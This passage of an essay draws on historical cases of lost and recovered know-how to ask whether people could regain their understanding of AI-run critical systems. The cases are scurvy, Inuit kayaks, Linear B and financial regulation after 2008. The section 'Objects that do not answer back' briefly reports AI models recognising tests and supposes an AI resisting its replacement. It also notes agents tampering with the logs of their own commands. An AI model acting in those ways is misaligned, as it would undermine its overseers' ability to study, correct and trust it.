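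Researchers recovered the knowledge of how to prevent scurvy partly by luck. In 1907 two Norwegians, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, were studying another disease of ships' crews and fed guinea pigs little but grain. The animals developed scurvy. Guinea pigs, like people but unlike most animals, cannot make their own vitamin C, so researchers now had a quick way to test foods. In 1918 Harriette Chick and colleagues in London found with guinea pigs that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as lemon juice. In 1932 chemists identified vitamin C as the substance that prevents scurvy. The knowledge had been missing for about fifty years, and researchers could now explain why the treatment worked, which they could not do before.

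### Kayaks from across the strait

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland lost several of their most important tools, including kayaks, bows and arrows, and barbed fish spears. Without these tools they could not hunt caribou effectively or follow sea mammals in open water. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) attribute the loss to an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older people who knew how to make them. The date is doubtful, because the British explorer John Ross reported in 1818 that the group had no boats. The climate may also have contributed. If colder years left little open water and little driftwood, people may have stopped building kayaks before they forgot how.

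Whatever the cause, the group went without kayaks for at least forty years. In the early 1860s, Inuit led by a shaman called Qitdlarssuaq arrived from the Baffin Island region and taught them to make kayaks, bows and fish spears again. The new kayaks were the broad kind used around Baffin Island. Over later decades, after renewed contact with other Greenlanders, they came to resemble the slimmer kayaks of west Greenland.

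The Polar Inuit had no manuals and apparently no old kayaks good enough to copy. There were perhaps 150 to 200 of them, so few people were left who might have worked out the design again. Boyd and colleagues use the case to argue that intelligent people who badly need a tool can fail to reinvent it. The Polar Inuit relearned kayak building entirely from people who had never lost the skill, and Greece likewise regained writing with help from abroad.

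### What was left to work with

The five recoveries had quite different starting points.

| Technique | What survived | Time without it, or needed to regain it | What people ended up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | Some records, a pilot plant | 8 years from the decision to restart | The old material, by a changed method |
| Submarine design | Drawings, submarines in service, an ally's designers | About 4 years from the Americans' arrival to the launch | A new design |
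| Roman concrete | Buildings, Vitruvius's book, the raw materials | More than 1,000 years | Modern cement, then part of the explanation |
| Cure for scurvy | Records of the trial, lemons | About 50 years | The old cure, with an explanation |
| Kayaks and bows | Neighbours who still made them | At least 40 years | The neighbours' design |

Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) examines how a country could give up nuclear weapons so thoroughly that it would struggle to rebuild them. Its framework can also be used to compare lost techniques. Ritchie describes a technology as materials, competencies, shared meanings, and institutions linked together. It can return as long as these elements still exist, even if they are no longer linked. Ritchie takes from Koretsky a distinction between "weak" decline, in which people have stopped using a technology but everything else is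 still in place, and "strong" decline, in which the materials have been destroyed or the people with the know-how are gone. Return from strong decline is very difficult but possible.

Ritchie argues that American warhead production in the 1990s was in weak decline and that the state acted to keep the decline from becoming strong. Fogbank production had declined further than the rest, since the plant and most of the staff were gone, but the laboratories, money and customer remained. The scurvy case fits this scheme less well because materials and institutions were intact and the navy was still issuing juice. An inspector checking for those things would have found no decline. A government could make the same mistake about its payment engineers if it counted manuals and job titles without asking the engineers to predict what a change to the system would do.

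Who can help also seems to depend on what is missing. A surviving object such as the pilot plant helps people who already know roughly what to do with it. Outsiders can supply skill, as the Inuit migrants and the American designers did. In the remaining cases, the people who worked out the answer had something the original makers had lacked.

### A more capable successor

The engineers who fixed Fogbank were worse at making it than their predecessors but better at finding out what was in it. GAO notes that their computer simulations could not show in 2000 whether a substitute would behave like Fogbank, but inspired much more confidence by 2007. Chick and her colleagues had an experimental animal and the new idea that a missing nutrient could cause disease. Seymour and colleagues could map the chemical elements in a fragment of wall under an electron microscope. In each case a narrow skill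 had been lost, but advances in general science made up for it.

People who worry about the threshold claim can reasonably say that these cases are therefore poor guides. Atrophy caused by AI would also weaken general science, as it weakens general knowledge in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. Future engineers might know less than today's about statistics, software and experiment, as well as about payment networks.

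The time needed to recover a technique depends heavily on how many related skills have also been lost. Suppose that rebuilding the network's fraud rules takes 20 skills, and that 17 of them, such as statistics and accounting, are also in daily use in other jobs. If only payment engineering has decayed, a team has to recover three skills, which would take a year and a half at six months each, one after another. If the skills used in the other jobs have decayed too, the team has to recover all 20, which would take ten years. In practice people would learn several skills at once, but they might need some before they could start on others.

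Europe after Rome shows what can happen when successors are not more capable. Medieval builders could walk into the Pantheon, and some libraries held copies of Vitruvius, yet nobody built with concrete on that scale for a thousand years. This suggests that objects and records alone are not enough to recover a technique, but the evidence is weak because medieval rulers had less money for such buildings and other ways to build them. Brunelleschi's dome in Florence, completed in 1436, is about as wide as the Pantheon's and is made of brick. Even capable people have little reason to recover a technique they do not need, whereas a country with a failing payment network would badly need the techniques to repair it.

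Stronger science did not always help. The doctors who gave up on lime juice for scurvy knew far more biology than Lind. They went wrong partly because bacteriology had just explained so many other diseases that it seemed likely to explain scurvy too. Lind had almost no sound theory, but he tested different treatments on twelve sick men. A society with much weaker science than today's could still run a trial like his. Suspending a fraud rule in one town and counting refused payments is the same kind of trial, and it needs patience and honest records more than advanced mathematics. The part of general science that most needs protecting may therefore be quite small.

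Researchers have so far found losses only in particular skills, not a general decline, and the cause of the broader fall in junior hiring is disputed. AI might also advance general science while fewer people understand it. The more capable successor would then be an AI system, and people would again face the question of whether they could check its answers using tools that do not share its faults.

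The choice of cases is also biased toward recovery, because historians write about techniques that came back, or that they at least know existed. A craft that vanished without leaving objects or records goes unnoticed. Some known techniques never returned. Greek fire, an incendiary weapon that the Byzantine navy used from the seventh century, was a state secret, and scholars still disagree about what was in it. Modern armies have had no reason to recover it, since their own incendiaries work at least as well. A lost technique matters much less when a substitute exists, and it is uncertain whether one exists for AI systems that run critical services.

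### Objects that do not answer back

None of these techniques changed while people were working to recover them. Roman concrete stays the same while a chemist examines it. Fogbank was hard to make, but the correct recipe did not change while the engineers were fixing theirs. A kayak can be taken apart, copied and put back together. By contrast, the AI systems in the payment example keep revising the code and making decisions that affect people while people study it.

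Unlike concrete in a laboratory, an AI system might respond to being studied. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave AI models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while a group of people scored 0.92. The experiment did not measure whether the models behaved differently once they recognized a test. An engineer who suspends a fraud rule in one town would need some way to conceal the test from the system, or to check the result against records that the system cannot alter.

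A running network also has an advantage over a ruin, because it keeps producing new evidence. Chemists took generations to explain the white lumps, but a network provides millions of examples a day, and engineers can change something and see the result by evening. Twentieth-century researchers recovered the cure for scurvy only when they found an animal in which they could produce the disease at will, which let them experiment in the same way.

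Waiting for people to relearn is also harder when the existing system is causing harm. While the NNSA relearned how to make Fogbank, the old warheads stayed on the submarines, and the Navy replaced their ageing parts. Britain kept its older submarines in service while Astute ran late. The old equipment still worked, at some expense, and ageing did not turn it against its owners. An old payment network would also go on paying wages while people learned how it worked, which could give them years. But if they were studying it because it had begun to refuse payments from a poor region, the region would have to live with the refusals until they finished.

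Scurvy is the only case here in which the delay itself caused the harm, because people kept falling ill while experts argued about tinned meat. But the search for a cure did not make the disease harder to cure. An AI system, however, might act to prevent its own replacement if its training had given it goals that depended on staying in operation. Nobody has reason to think an ordinary payment network would do this, though some agents in the Hugging Face break-in tampered with the records of their own commands.

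## Writing and administration after the Late Bronze Age collapse

Around 1200 BCE, Greece lost its system of government record-keeping, along with everyone who could read it. Historians usually hold that nobody there wrote anything for the next four centuries. Other states around the eastern Mediterranean fell or shrank at about the same time, in the Late Bronze Age collapse. Historians still disagree about how much of it to blame on drought, earthquakes, famine and invasion. The Greek loss is a closer parallel to the payment network than the loss of kayaks or concrete is, because officials had used the lost skill to run an economy.

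### What palace officials wrote down

From about 1400 BCE, Greek-speaking rulers, whom archaeologists call Mycenaeans, governed much of southern Greece and Crete from palaces such as Mycenae, Pylos and Knossos. Palace officials collected taxes in goods, managed flocks and land, kept lists of workers and sent offerings to shrines. They recorded all this on clay tablets in Linear B, a script in which most signs stand for a syllable such as *ti* or *po*. They did not bake the clay, since they needed each record for only a few months. The tablets survive because the fires that destroyed the palaces baked them.

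Few people seem to have written the tablets. Specialists can tell the writers apart by their handwriting, and Palaima (1987), in *Comments on Mycenaean Literacy*, gives 60 to 100 writers at Knossos, 33 to 45 at Pylos, 14 at Mycenae and 4 at Thebes. The total is 111 to 163 people, who were probably not all alive at once. For Pylos, Evrenopoulos (2024), in *Scribes and their handnotes*, reports more recent estimates of 38 to 42 and thinks the true number could be as high as 50. These counts include only people whose last tablets were preserved by fire, so more must have known the script.

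All but nine of the 4,806 inscriptions in Palaima's count clearly concern palace business. He found it "perfectly astounding" that no Mycenaean seems ever to have scratched a full inscription on a broken pot. The many Mycenaean words for occupations include none for a scribe. Palaima infers that the writers were administrators who learned the script from the managers of their own departments.

They also wrote for colleagues who already knew the work. Evrenopoulos points out that one writer at Pylos used the sign for *o* to mean "appendages", while others used it to mean "debt". A stranger who knew every sign would still have had to ask the writer what some entries meant, much as Naur's programmers had to ask the people who had written a program.

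The palace fires ended the taxes and inventories that scribes used the script to record, so no one had a reason to teach it. If the youngest scribe at Pylos was 20 when the palace burned and lived to 60, the last person who could read its records died about 40 years later.

### Where writing survived

Some other societies lost much less. In *Resilience and Rebirth* (2024), the archaeologist Cline summarises his book *After 1177 B.C.*, which follows eight societies through the collapse. He finds that the Assyrians and Babylonians were resilient, the Cypriots and Phoenicians transformed themselves, and the Hittites, who had ruled an empire in what is now Turkey, collapsed almost as completely as the Mycenaeans. What happened to writing varied just as much among these societies.

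| Region | Writing before the collapse | Writing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | Linear B, in palace offices | Lost |
| Hittite lands | Cuneiform on clay tablets, and hieroglyphs on monuments and seals | Cuneiform lost, hieroglyphs kept |
| Cyprus | A local syllabic script, mostly on trade goods and personal objects | Kept |
| Phoenicia (roughly modern Lebanon) | An early alphabet | Kept, and later exported |
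| Egypt | Hieroglyphs and a faster everyday script | Kept |
| Assyria and Babylonia | Cuneiform | Kept |

The Hittite state used two scripts, and only one survived its fall. Hittite officials wrote their archives in cuneiform, and that tradition ended with the central government. Local rulers also used the other script, hieroglyphs that recorded a related language called Luwian, to proclaim their power in public. One such ruler was the king's viceroy at Karkamish in Syria, an office that descendants of a Hittite king had held since the fourteenth century BCE, according to Hawkins and Weeden. Weeden reports that new inscriptions from Karkamish and its neighbours are filling in what had looked like a dark age, and that rulers there still expressed power largely in the Hittite manner.

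Writers on Cyprus had no single employer. In *Cypro-Minoan and Its Writers*, Donnelly (2024) describes traders who probably learned the script on the job and used it to mark jars, ingots and tools. Other Cypriots wrote what are probably their names on bowls and seals. She argues that, across the region, the scripts of administrative centres tended to disappear, while those of overseas traders often survived. Only about 300 Cypriot inscriptions are long enough to record a word, far fewer than the Linear B inscriptions that Palaima counted. So the number of separate reasons for learning may have mattered more here than the number of learners, which matters in Henrich's model of skill loss.

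These cases are few and differ in many ways besides writing. Egypt and Assyria kept their scripts partly because they kept their kings and temples, so they show only that a skill can outlast a crisis if its institutions do. Cyprus and the Hittite lands are more instructive, because the scripts that survived there were ones that people outside the failed central offices also used.

### Letters from the Phoenicians

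Writing reappeared in Greece in the eighth century BCE, in an alphabet that the Greeks adapted from the Phoenicians. The Phoenician alphabet had 22 letters, all for consonants. Greek lacked some of those sounds, so the Greeks used the spare letters for vowels. *Aleph*, which had stood for a catch in the throat, became *alpha*, the vowel *a*.

The palace officials had used writing to keep track of the population, but the Greeks who adopted the alphabet used it for very different purposes. One early inscription, on a cup found on the Italian island of Ischia, is a poem about drinking, and another, on a jug from Athens, awards the jug to the best dancer. People wrote their names on pots, graves and rocks. They soon published laws too. Palaima lists eight communities on Crete that set up legal codes. In one of the oldest, the citizens of Dreros limited the power of their officials by barring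 a man who had served as chief magistrate from holding the office again for ten years.

More people learned to write with the alphabet, but Palaima doubts that the difficulty of Linear B had held the Mycenaeans back. Linear B had only 59 basic signs. The later Cypriot script, with 55 or 56, was used for epitaphs, dedications and contracts, and competed with the alphabet for at least five centuries. Palaima thinks a "narrow cultural attitude toward writing" was the more likely obstacle, but he warns that the evidence is skewed because archaeologists have mostly excavated palaces.

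The Greeks of the eighth century BC regained the ability to write, but nobody restored the palace economy or the administration that had once depended on writing. They lived in small, self-governing communities that had no use for a central office to keep records of sheep.

### Did Greece really stop writing?

Waal (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, disputes the four-century gap. She argues that the Greeks adopted the alphabet in or before the eleventh century BCE and at first wrote on materials that have since rotted. Her best evidence is the direction of writing. The Phoenicians had settled on writing from right to left by the eleventh century, but early Greek inscriptions run either way, as older texts from the Levant do. If the Greeks learned from eighth-century Phoenicians, they must have dropped their teachers' fixed direction and happened to revive a much older practice. Waal also counts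 33 local versions of the Greek alphabet. They all have vowel signs, so they must share an ancestor, and she thinks they would have needed more than a few decades to become so different.

She makes a similar argument about Linear B. Its curved, elaborate signs suit ink better than clay, and Mycenaean kings exchanged letters with the Hittite court. If officials also wrote on palm leaves or leather, the surviving tablets could give much too narrow a picture of who wrote and why.

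Waal admits that her case rests largely on indirect evidence. The main difficulty is that a great deal of pottery survives from the eleventh to the ninth centuries, and none of it carries a Greek inscription that scholars accept as certain. She replies that people in the Near East wrote cuneiform for three thousand years and rarely put it on pots. The record on Cyprus also has a gap, from about 950 BCE until the eighth century, although the script plainly stayed in use. The lack of early Greek inscriptions is therefore weaker evidence against her case than it looks.

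Sherratt, in *Visible Writing*, argues that the gap in Greek writing was real and complete. She calls Linear B "almost a closely guarded secret" and points out that Greeks could have seen writing long before they adopted it. A bowl with a Phoenician inscription, left in a tomb at Knossos, dates from the early ninth century BCE or about a century earlier. In her view, people need a purpose for writing, as well as exposure to it, before they take it up, and she connects the eighth-century revival with the Greeks' growing sense of a shared language and identity. Donnelly's evidence from Tiryns fits this view. After the palace there fell, people marked more than fifty jars with Cypriot signs, but nothing suggests that their Greek neighbours began to write.

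Scholars disagree about when the Greeks adopted the alphabet. In *On the "Phoenician letters"* (2018), Waal notes that proposed dates range from the fourteenth century to the eighth or seventh, and that classicists mostly favour the eighth. Leiden University's project *From Aleph to Alpha*, which lists Waal as its contact, will study the question until 2031. If Waal is right that the alphabet arrived earlier, Greece may have had little or no time without writing, and one script simply replaced another. On either account, Linear B disappeared and its successor came from abroad. The length of the gap is the least certain part of this history, so it is a poor basis for estimating how long a society might take to recover from a loss of understanding.

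### Reading the tablets again

The Greeks who adopted the alphabet could not read Linear B, and nobody else could for more than three thousand years. The British archaeologist Arthur Evans found tablets at Knossos in 1900 and was convinced that their language was not Greek. In the 1940s the American classicist Alice Kober showed that some words kept the same stem but changed their endings, as Greek and Latin words do. This meant that certain signs must share a consonant or a vowel.

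Michael Ventris, an English architect, built on this by arranging the signs in a grid, with a shared consonant along each row and a shared vowel down each column, so that one correct sound value would help to fix many others. He guessed that some words found only on the Cretan tablets were place names, including Knossos and its harbour Amnisos. When he filled in the grid, other words began to look like an old form of Greek. This surprised Ventris, who had expected a language related to Etruscan, and he announced the finding in 1952.

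The archaeologist Carl Blegen soon tested Ventris's sound values independently, on a newly cleaned tablet from Pylos that Ventris had not used. The signs beside a drawing of a three-legged cauldron read *ti-ri-po*, or "tripod". The signs beside drawings of jars with four handles, three handles and no handles read as the Greek words for "four-handled", "three-handled" and "handleless". A wrong decipherment would be unlikely to match the pictures so well.

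Ventris had no living reader of Linear B to consult, but the script recorded Greek, which people had never stopped speaking. Scholars could also already read the later Cypriot script, which shares a few signs with Linear B. Linear A, the older Cretan script from which Linear B developed, has many of the same signs, so scholars can guess roughly how its words sounded. They still cannot understand it because its language died out. Records of the payment network might present the same problem if they survived but the engineering language they were written in did not.

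### Who would the neighbour be?

The Greeks recovered writing because the Phoenicians had kept it, just as the Polar Inuit recovered kayaks from visitors. The Phoenicians had never known Linear B, but their own script met the same need. This makes help easier to find than it might seem. A country that had lost control of its payment network would need only people somewhere who could still run payments in a way they understood, even if they did not understand that particular network.

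If every society relied on the same automated systems, there might be no such people, however much their banks and laws differed. Cline recommends that societies prepare a second and even a third system for administration, trade, food production and banking in case the first fails, which he concedes is common sense. The collapse also suggests that a backup should be independent of the main system, since the scripts that survived had other users and purposes and did not depend on the offices that failed. A backup payment system maintained by the same AI model as the main one would not be independent in this way.

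The neighbour could be a group within a country, such as an industry, a religious community or a set of small banks that settled their accounts by a method their own staff understood. The group would have to use its method regularly, as the Cypriot traders did, and be in contact with the rest of society.

Recovery would be possible even without a neighbour. People invented writing from nothing at least three times, in Mesopotamia, China and Central America. Knowing that something can be done also helps a great deal. Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English, saw that his American neighbours communicated through marks on paper. By 1821, after about a dozen years of work, he had devised a script of some 85 signs for his own language. Donnelly notes that he borrowed the shapes of some Roman letters but gave them different sounds. People who had forgotten how to run a payment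 network would still know that their grandparents had run one. They might therefore be in Sequoyah's position, which is much better than that of the first inventors, but a dozen years would be a long time to go without a way to pay wages.

### The palaces stopped

The comparison has a serious limit, because the Greek palaces collapsed before people lost the knowledge of writing. The threshold claim is about people losing their understanding while the payment network still works. No Greek of the eleventh century had to control a palace whose records he could not read, so the case cannot test whether control requires understanding, or whether people could rely on a system's account of itself. It is mainly relevant to premise 2, the decay of expertise, and to whether outside help can reverse that decay.

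The Greeks could also live without the writing and administration they had lost. Settlements became fewer and smaller, and Cline objects to historians calling the period a mere transition, because that plays down how much people suffered. But farmers could grow food without tablets to record it. A modern city has only a few days' food in its shops, and its residents need working payment systems to buy more.

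A payment network that is still running is easier to study than one that has stopped, but it is also harder to replace. After the palaces fell, no official remained to insist on Linear B, and nobody had to give up a working service to try the alphabet. Engineers who designed a simpler payment network that people understood would have to win over customers who still received their wages through the old one every month.

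## How regulators rebuilt their understanding of finance after 2008

The financial system that regulators misunderstood in 2008 is a closer parallel to the payment network than the Mycenaean palaces are, because most of it kept running and changing while regulators studied it. The palaces had burned before anyone forgot how to read their records. Nobody had ever understood the financial system as a whole, so regulators were catching up with it rather than recovering lost knowledge.

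### Layers, links and private contracts

Banks had long turned home loans into securities by pooling several thousand mortgages and selling investors slices of the repayments. By the 2000s they were pooling slices of those securities into a second layer, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and slices of CDOs into a third, the CDO-squared. In *Rethinking the financial network* (2009), Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, estimated how many pages an investor would have to read to understand each product.

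| Product | Made from | Pages to read |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage security | 5,000 mortgages | 200 |
| CDO | Slices of 150 mortgage securities | 30,300 |
| CDO-squared | Slices of 125 CDOs | 3.8 million |

The last figure corrects Haldane's, which was more than 1 billion pages. He multiplied the pages of the mortgage documents by the 300 pages of a CDO prospectus when he should have added them. The correct total is 300 + 125 × (300 + 150 × 200), or 3,787,800 pages. Even this counts many documents more than once, because a CDO-squared without any overlap would contain 93.75 million mortgages, more than the number of first mortgages American homeowners had.

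The correction matters for the threshold claim because a hundred people, each reading a page every two minutes, could finish 3.8 million pages in about eight months but would need nearly two centuries for a billion. People could therefore have understood the product, but no investor would spend eight months on one purchase, and most relied on credit ratings.

The links between firms were even harder to see. Banks and insurers had sold one another credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, in private "over the counter" deals instead of on an exchange. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, traders believed it was a party to about $5 trillion of swaps, and the market froze. Haldane puts the net payouts at only about $5 billion. He notes that engineers who model the American electricity grid have data on 14,000 power stations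 and the 20,000 lines between them, whereas financial supervisors had data on individual firms but very little on the links between them.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, concluded that policymakers had lacked "a clear grasp of the financial system they were charged with overseeing". A month before Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still asking what exposures Lehman's derivatives created. Managers at the insurer AIG did not know the terms of their company's swaps.

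Ignorance was only part of the problem, since the Commission also found that regulators had ample powers they chose not to use. The Baseline Scenario's *A few words on Lehman* (2010) quotes a court-appointed examiner's finding that Lehman failed the New York Fed's stress tests in 2008 and that no agency seems to have required it to respond. The examiner, Anton Valukas, told Congress that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had lacked the authority to act. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, had the authority but not the skills, as Courthouse News reports. Together the two agencies might have understood Lehman well enough, but they did not combine their skills and authority.

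Investigators later learned much more. Valukas's team sorted through 25 million documents and wrote a 2,200-page report. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission took 18 months and almost $10 million, according to Marketplace (2011), but all four of its Republican members dissented. One, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, complained that "if everything explains the financial crisis, then in the end, nothing does". Some basic facts also stayed in dispute. When the commission asked Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, whether Lehman had been solvent, he said he still could not answer.

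### Nineteen banks in ten weeks

By early 2009 investors distrusted American banks partly because they could not tell how large the banks' losses would be. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies responded with a stress test of the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Bernanke (2009), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, described the method in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*.

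1. The agencies invented a recession worse than most forecasters expected, and each bank estimated its losses and earnings in it.
2. More than 150 examiners and analysts spent ten weeks questioning these estimates. They compared banks with one another, looked for outliers, and corrected assumptions that seemed too hopeful.
3. They ran their own statistical models on loan data that the banks had to supply in a standard format.
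4. They calculated how much capital each bank would need to keep lending through the recession.

The 19 banks stood to lose about $600 billion more in 2009 and 2010. Ten of them needed $185 billion in extra capital, of which they had already found $110 billion. Examiners normally keep such findings secret, but the Federal Reserve (2009) published them bank by bank because it thought clear information would restore confidence. The Treasury promised to supply any capital that private investors would not, so a bad result did not have to start a run. Nine of the ten banks raised the money without government help.

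Supervisors thus learned to predict what one kind of shock would do to each bank, but not how trouble would spread between banks. The test also left out sudden withdrawals by depositors. Outsiders could check the results only roughly. The International Monetary Fund's estimate implied loan losses of about 8 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent in the test.

Congress made bank stress tests annual in 2010, but they still cover only the dangers that their designers think to include. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had not yet been required to take the test, which would probably have missed the problem anyway. The severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall, but the bank lost money because they rose.

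### Identifiers, trade records and living wills

Lehman's trading partners struggled to add up what it owed them, partly because it traded through hundreds of subsidiaries that different databases listed under different names. In 2012 the G20 governments endorsed a common code, the legal entity identifier, which uses 20 letters and digits to identify one company anywhere in the world. The Office of Financial Research, a Treasury agency that Congress created in 2010 to collect data on risks to the whole financial system, has worked on such standards. According to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*, the number of codes grew from 1.97 million in 2021 to 3.08 million in 2025. Supervisors can use the codes to join records that they previously could not connect, though a code explains nothing about the company it identifies.

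Regulators had to get the records from firms. In September 2009 the G20 governments agreed that firms should report all over-the-counter derivatives to trade repositories, databases that supervisors can search. Since 2014 the European Union has required both parties to a trade to report it. Many of the early reports did not match, which made the data hard to use but revealed errors that a single report would have hidden.

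Since 2012, American law has also required the largest banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, which explain how the bank could go bankrupt without a rescue or wider damage. To write one, a bank has to work out which subsidiaries provide which services. In 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks. In 2024 the agencies found weaknesses in four of the eight, all in how the banks would unwind their derivatives.

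No government has yet used a resolution plan to wind up a giant bank. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but arranged a sale to UBS instead. In a 2010 speech quoted in Finextra's *From facebook friends to Al'Qaeda*, Haldane observed that no institution worth more than $100 billion had gone through resolution in the crisis without serious harm to others. Supervisors now know much more about how to shut down such a bank, but it is uncertain whether they could do it safely.

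### Banks that still struggle to add up their risks

During the crisis, many banks could not quickly say how much they stood to lose if a particular firm failed. In January 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, published principles for collecting and reporting data on risk. The largest banks had until January 2016 to comply. A-Team Insight reports that the first assessment after that deadline found only one fully compliant bank, and the next found three. The Basel Committee's latest assessment, *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), covers 31 banks. According to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, it found two fully compliant banks and no principle that every bank had fully adopted.

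The count excludes any bank that falls even slightly short on one of the 11 principles, but average compliance barely improved either, rising by 0.03 on a four-point scale between 2019 and 2022. Forvis Mazars (2024), a consultancy, notes that average compliance fell for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports.

The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) describes banks that still have trouble tracing a figure back to its origin and producing an unplanned report in a crisis, when supervisors most need one. It gives no new count. Mergers and new products keep changing what banks have to trace, so here too understanding has to keep up with change. A-Team Insight adds that banks lack people with the right skills and have planned poorly for successors. Supervisors evidently understand the banks better than they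 did in 2008, but much of what they know rests on data that the banks cannot fully trace.

### A crash that took five months to explain

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell almost 1,000 points below its previous close and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Some shares briefly traded for one cent and others for $100,000. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published their explanation of this "flash crash" on 30 September, nearly five months later.

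According to the regulators, a fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Futures prices stopped falling when the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

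Five years later, American prosecutors offered a new explanation for the crash. They charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and argued that these had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists disagree about how much his orders mattered.

Part of the delay came from poor records. Exchanges and brokers kept separate logs in different formats, and the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes joining them as "cumbersome, complex, and time-consuming". In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, to track every order for shares and options across all markets. It approved their plan in 2016, and in July 2024, 14 years after the crash, the exchanges reported that the database was complete.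 They had designed it to take in 58 billion records a day, but it has received many more. Running it was expected to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million.

### What governments cut in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have since begun to discard some of these records. The SEC first exempted exchanges from collecting most customers' names and addresses, and in January 2026 it let them delete the ones they already held. It had a good reason, since a single database of everyone's trades threatens privacy and attracts thieves, but investigators now have to ask brokers separately who placed an order. In March the SEC (2026) also let exchanges delete data older than three years and process new data more slowly, which should save $50 million to $70 million a year. Sarao's prosecutors brought their case almost five years after the flash crash, so under a three-year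 limit the oldest evidence might have been deleted. In April the SEC asked the public whether it should abolish the audit trail, according to the law firm Katten.

The Office of Financial Research has lost more. It had the equivalent of 189 full-time staff in the 2025 budget year and plans for 72 in 2026 and 2027. Its spending is due to fall from $100.5 million in 2025 to $62.0 million in 2027. It has shut down an analysis platform it had built for all the member agencies of the government's financial stability council. Regulators wrote its data standards into seven rules in 2024 and none in 2025. Large financial firms pay for the office through fees, so the cuts do not reduce the government's deficit (Government Executive, 2026).

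The office has been cut before. Competition Policy International relays a 2018 report that it was laying off 40 people and cutting its budget by a quarter. Its staff then grew from 111 in 2021 to 189 in 2025, and the current cuts will undo that growth in about a year. Feldberg writes in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system* that early drafts of the July 2025 budget law would have abolished the office. The Treasury defends the current cuts as a matter of efficiency, and says that AI tools, including an in-house chatbot, let staff concentrate on analysis.

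The stress tests may also become less informative. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and asking for comments on its scenarios before each test. Banks reasonably want to know the rules that set their capital requirements, but a bank that knows the models can arrange its business to score well on the tests.

### Simpler, slower and better recorded

Regulators came to understand finance partly by making it easier to understand. Haldane had recommended this in 2009, using the economist Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Suppose each added part carries a 1 per cent chance of an interruption that makes the unfinished piece fall apart. A watchmaker who assembles the whole watch without sub-assemblies succeeds in 0.99<sup>1000</sup> of his attempts, or about 4 in 100,000. One who builds sub-assemblies of ten parts completes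 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90 per cent, of those he starts, and an interruption ruins only one of them. Financial firms had instead built products such as the CDO-squared, which mixed pieces of so many loans that nobody could deal with one part separately.

One remedy was the central counterparty, a clearing house that stands between the two sides of every trade. If 100 firms all trade with one another, a supervisor has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 relationships to follow. If each trades only with the clearing house, there are 100. Clearing houses now handle most interest-rate derivatives, but, as Haldane acknowledged, the benefits last only as long as the clearing house itself cannot fail. He also reported that firms had cancelled redundant swaps with one another, which reduced the total by as much as 30 per cent.

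In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Haldane and Vasileios Madouros applied the same idea to the rules. A dog catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of view stays roughly constant, without solving any equations. Using pre-crisis data on about 100 large banks, they found that a crude ratio of capital to total assets was better at distinguishing the banks that later failed than the official ratio, which depended on millions of estimated risk weights. Outsiders can also check whether a bank complies with a simple rule.

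Governments followed this advice only in part. Regulators introduced a minimum for the crude ratio but kept the complicated one. The Dodd-Frank Act, which created much of the new American system, runs to 2,300 pages, according to *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (Kutler, 2026). Exchanges now halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves too far, which slows trading a little at dangerous moments. The CDO-squared disappeared mainly because investors stopped buying it, which didn't require anyone to read 3.8 million pages.

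### Lenders that supervisors see less well

Sceptics argue that regulators now understand banks better because much of the risk has moved elsewhere. When supervisors demand more capital and data from banks, some borrowers turn to hedge funds, private credit funds and other lenders that face fewer demands. Non-bank institutions, including pension funds and insurers, now hold about half of the world's financial assets.

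In March 2021 Archegos, a firm that invested one family's fortune, collapsed and cost its banks more than $10 billion. It had built up its positions through private derivatives with several banks, none of which knew how much Archegos owed the others. The same lack of information had existed on a larger scale in 2008. American rules for reporting the kind of derivative Archegos used took effect only eight months after its collapse.

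Evidence from the repo market, in which firms borrow for short periods against securities, supports both the sceptics and their opponents. The Inquiry Commission had listed it among the markets hidden from view before the crisis. By 2025 the Office of Financial Research had collected data on more than $5 trillion of the market that regulators had never seen, in addition to the $7 trillion already visible. So regulators can start monitoring risk in places they couldn't see before, but they took about 15 years to get data on this two-fifths of the market, and the office is now losing most of its staff.

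### What regulators had that an AI-run network might lack

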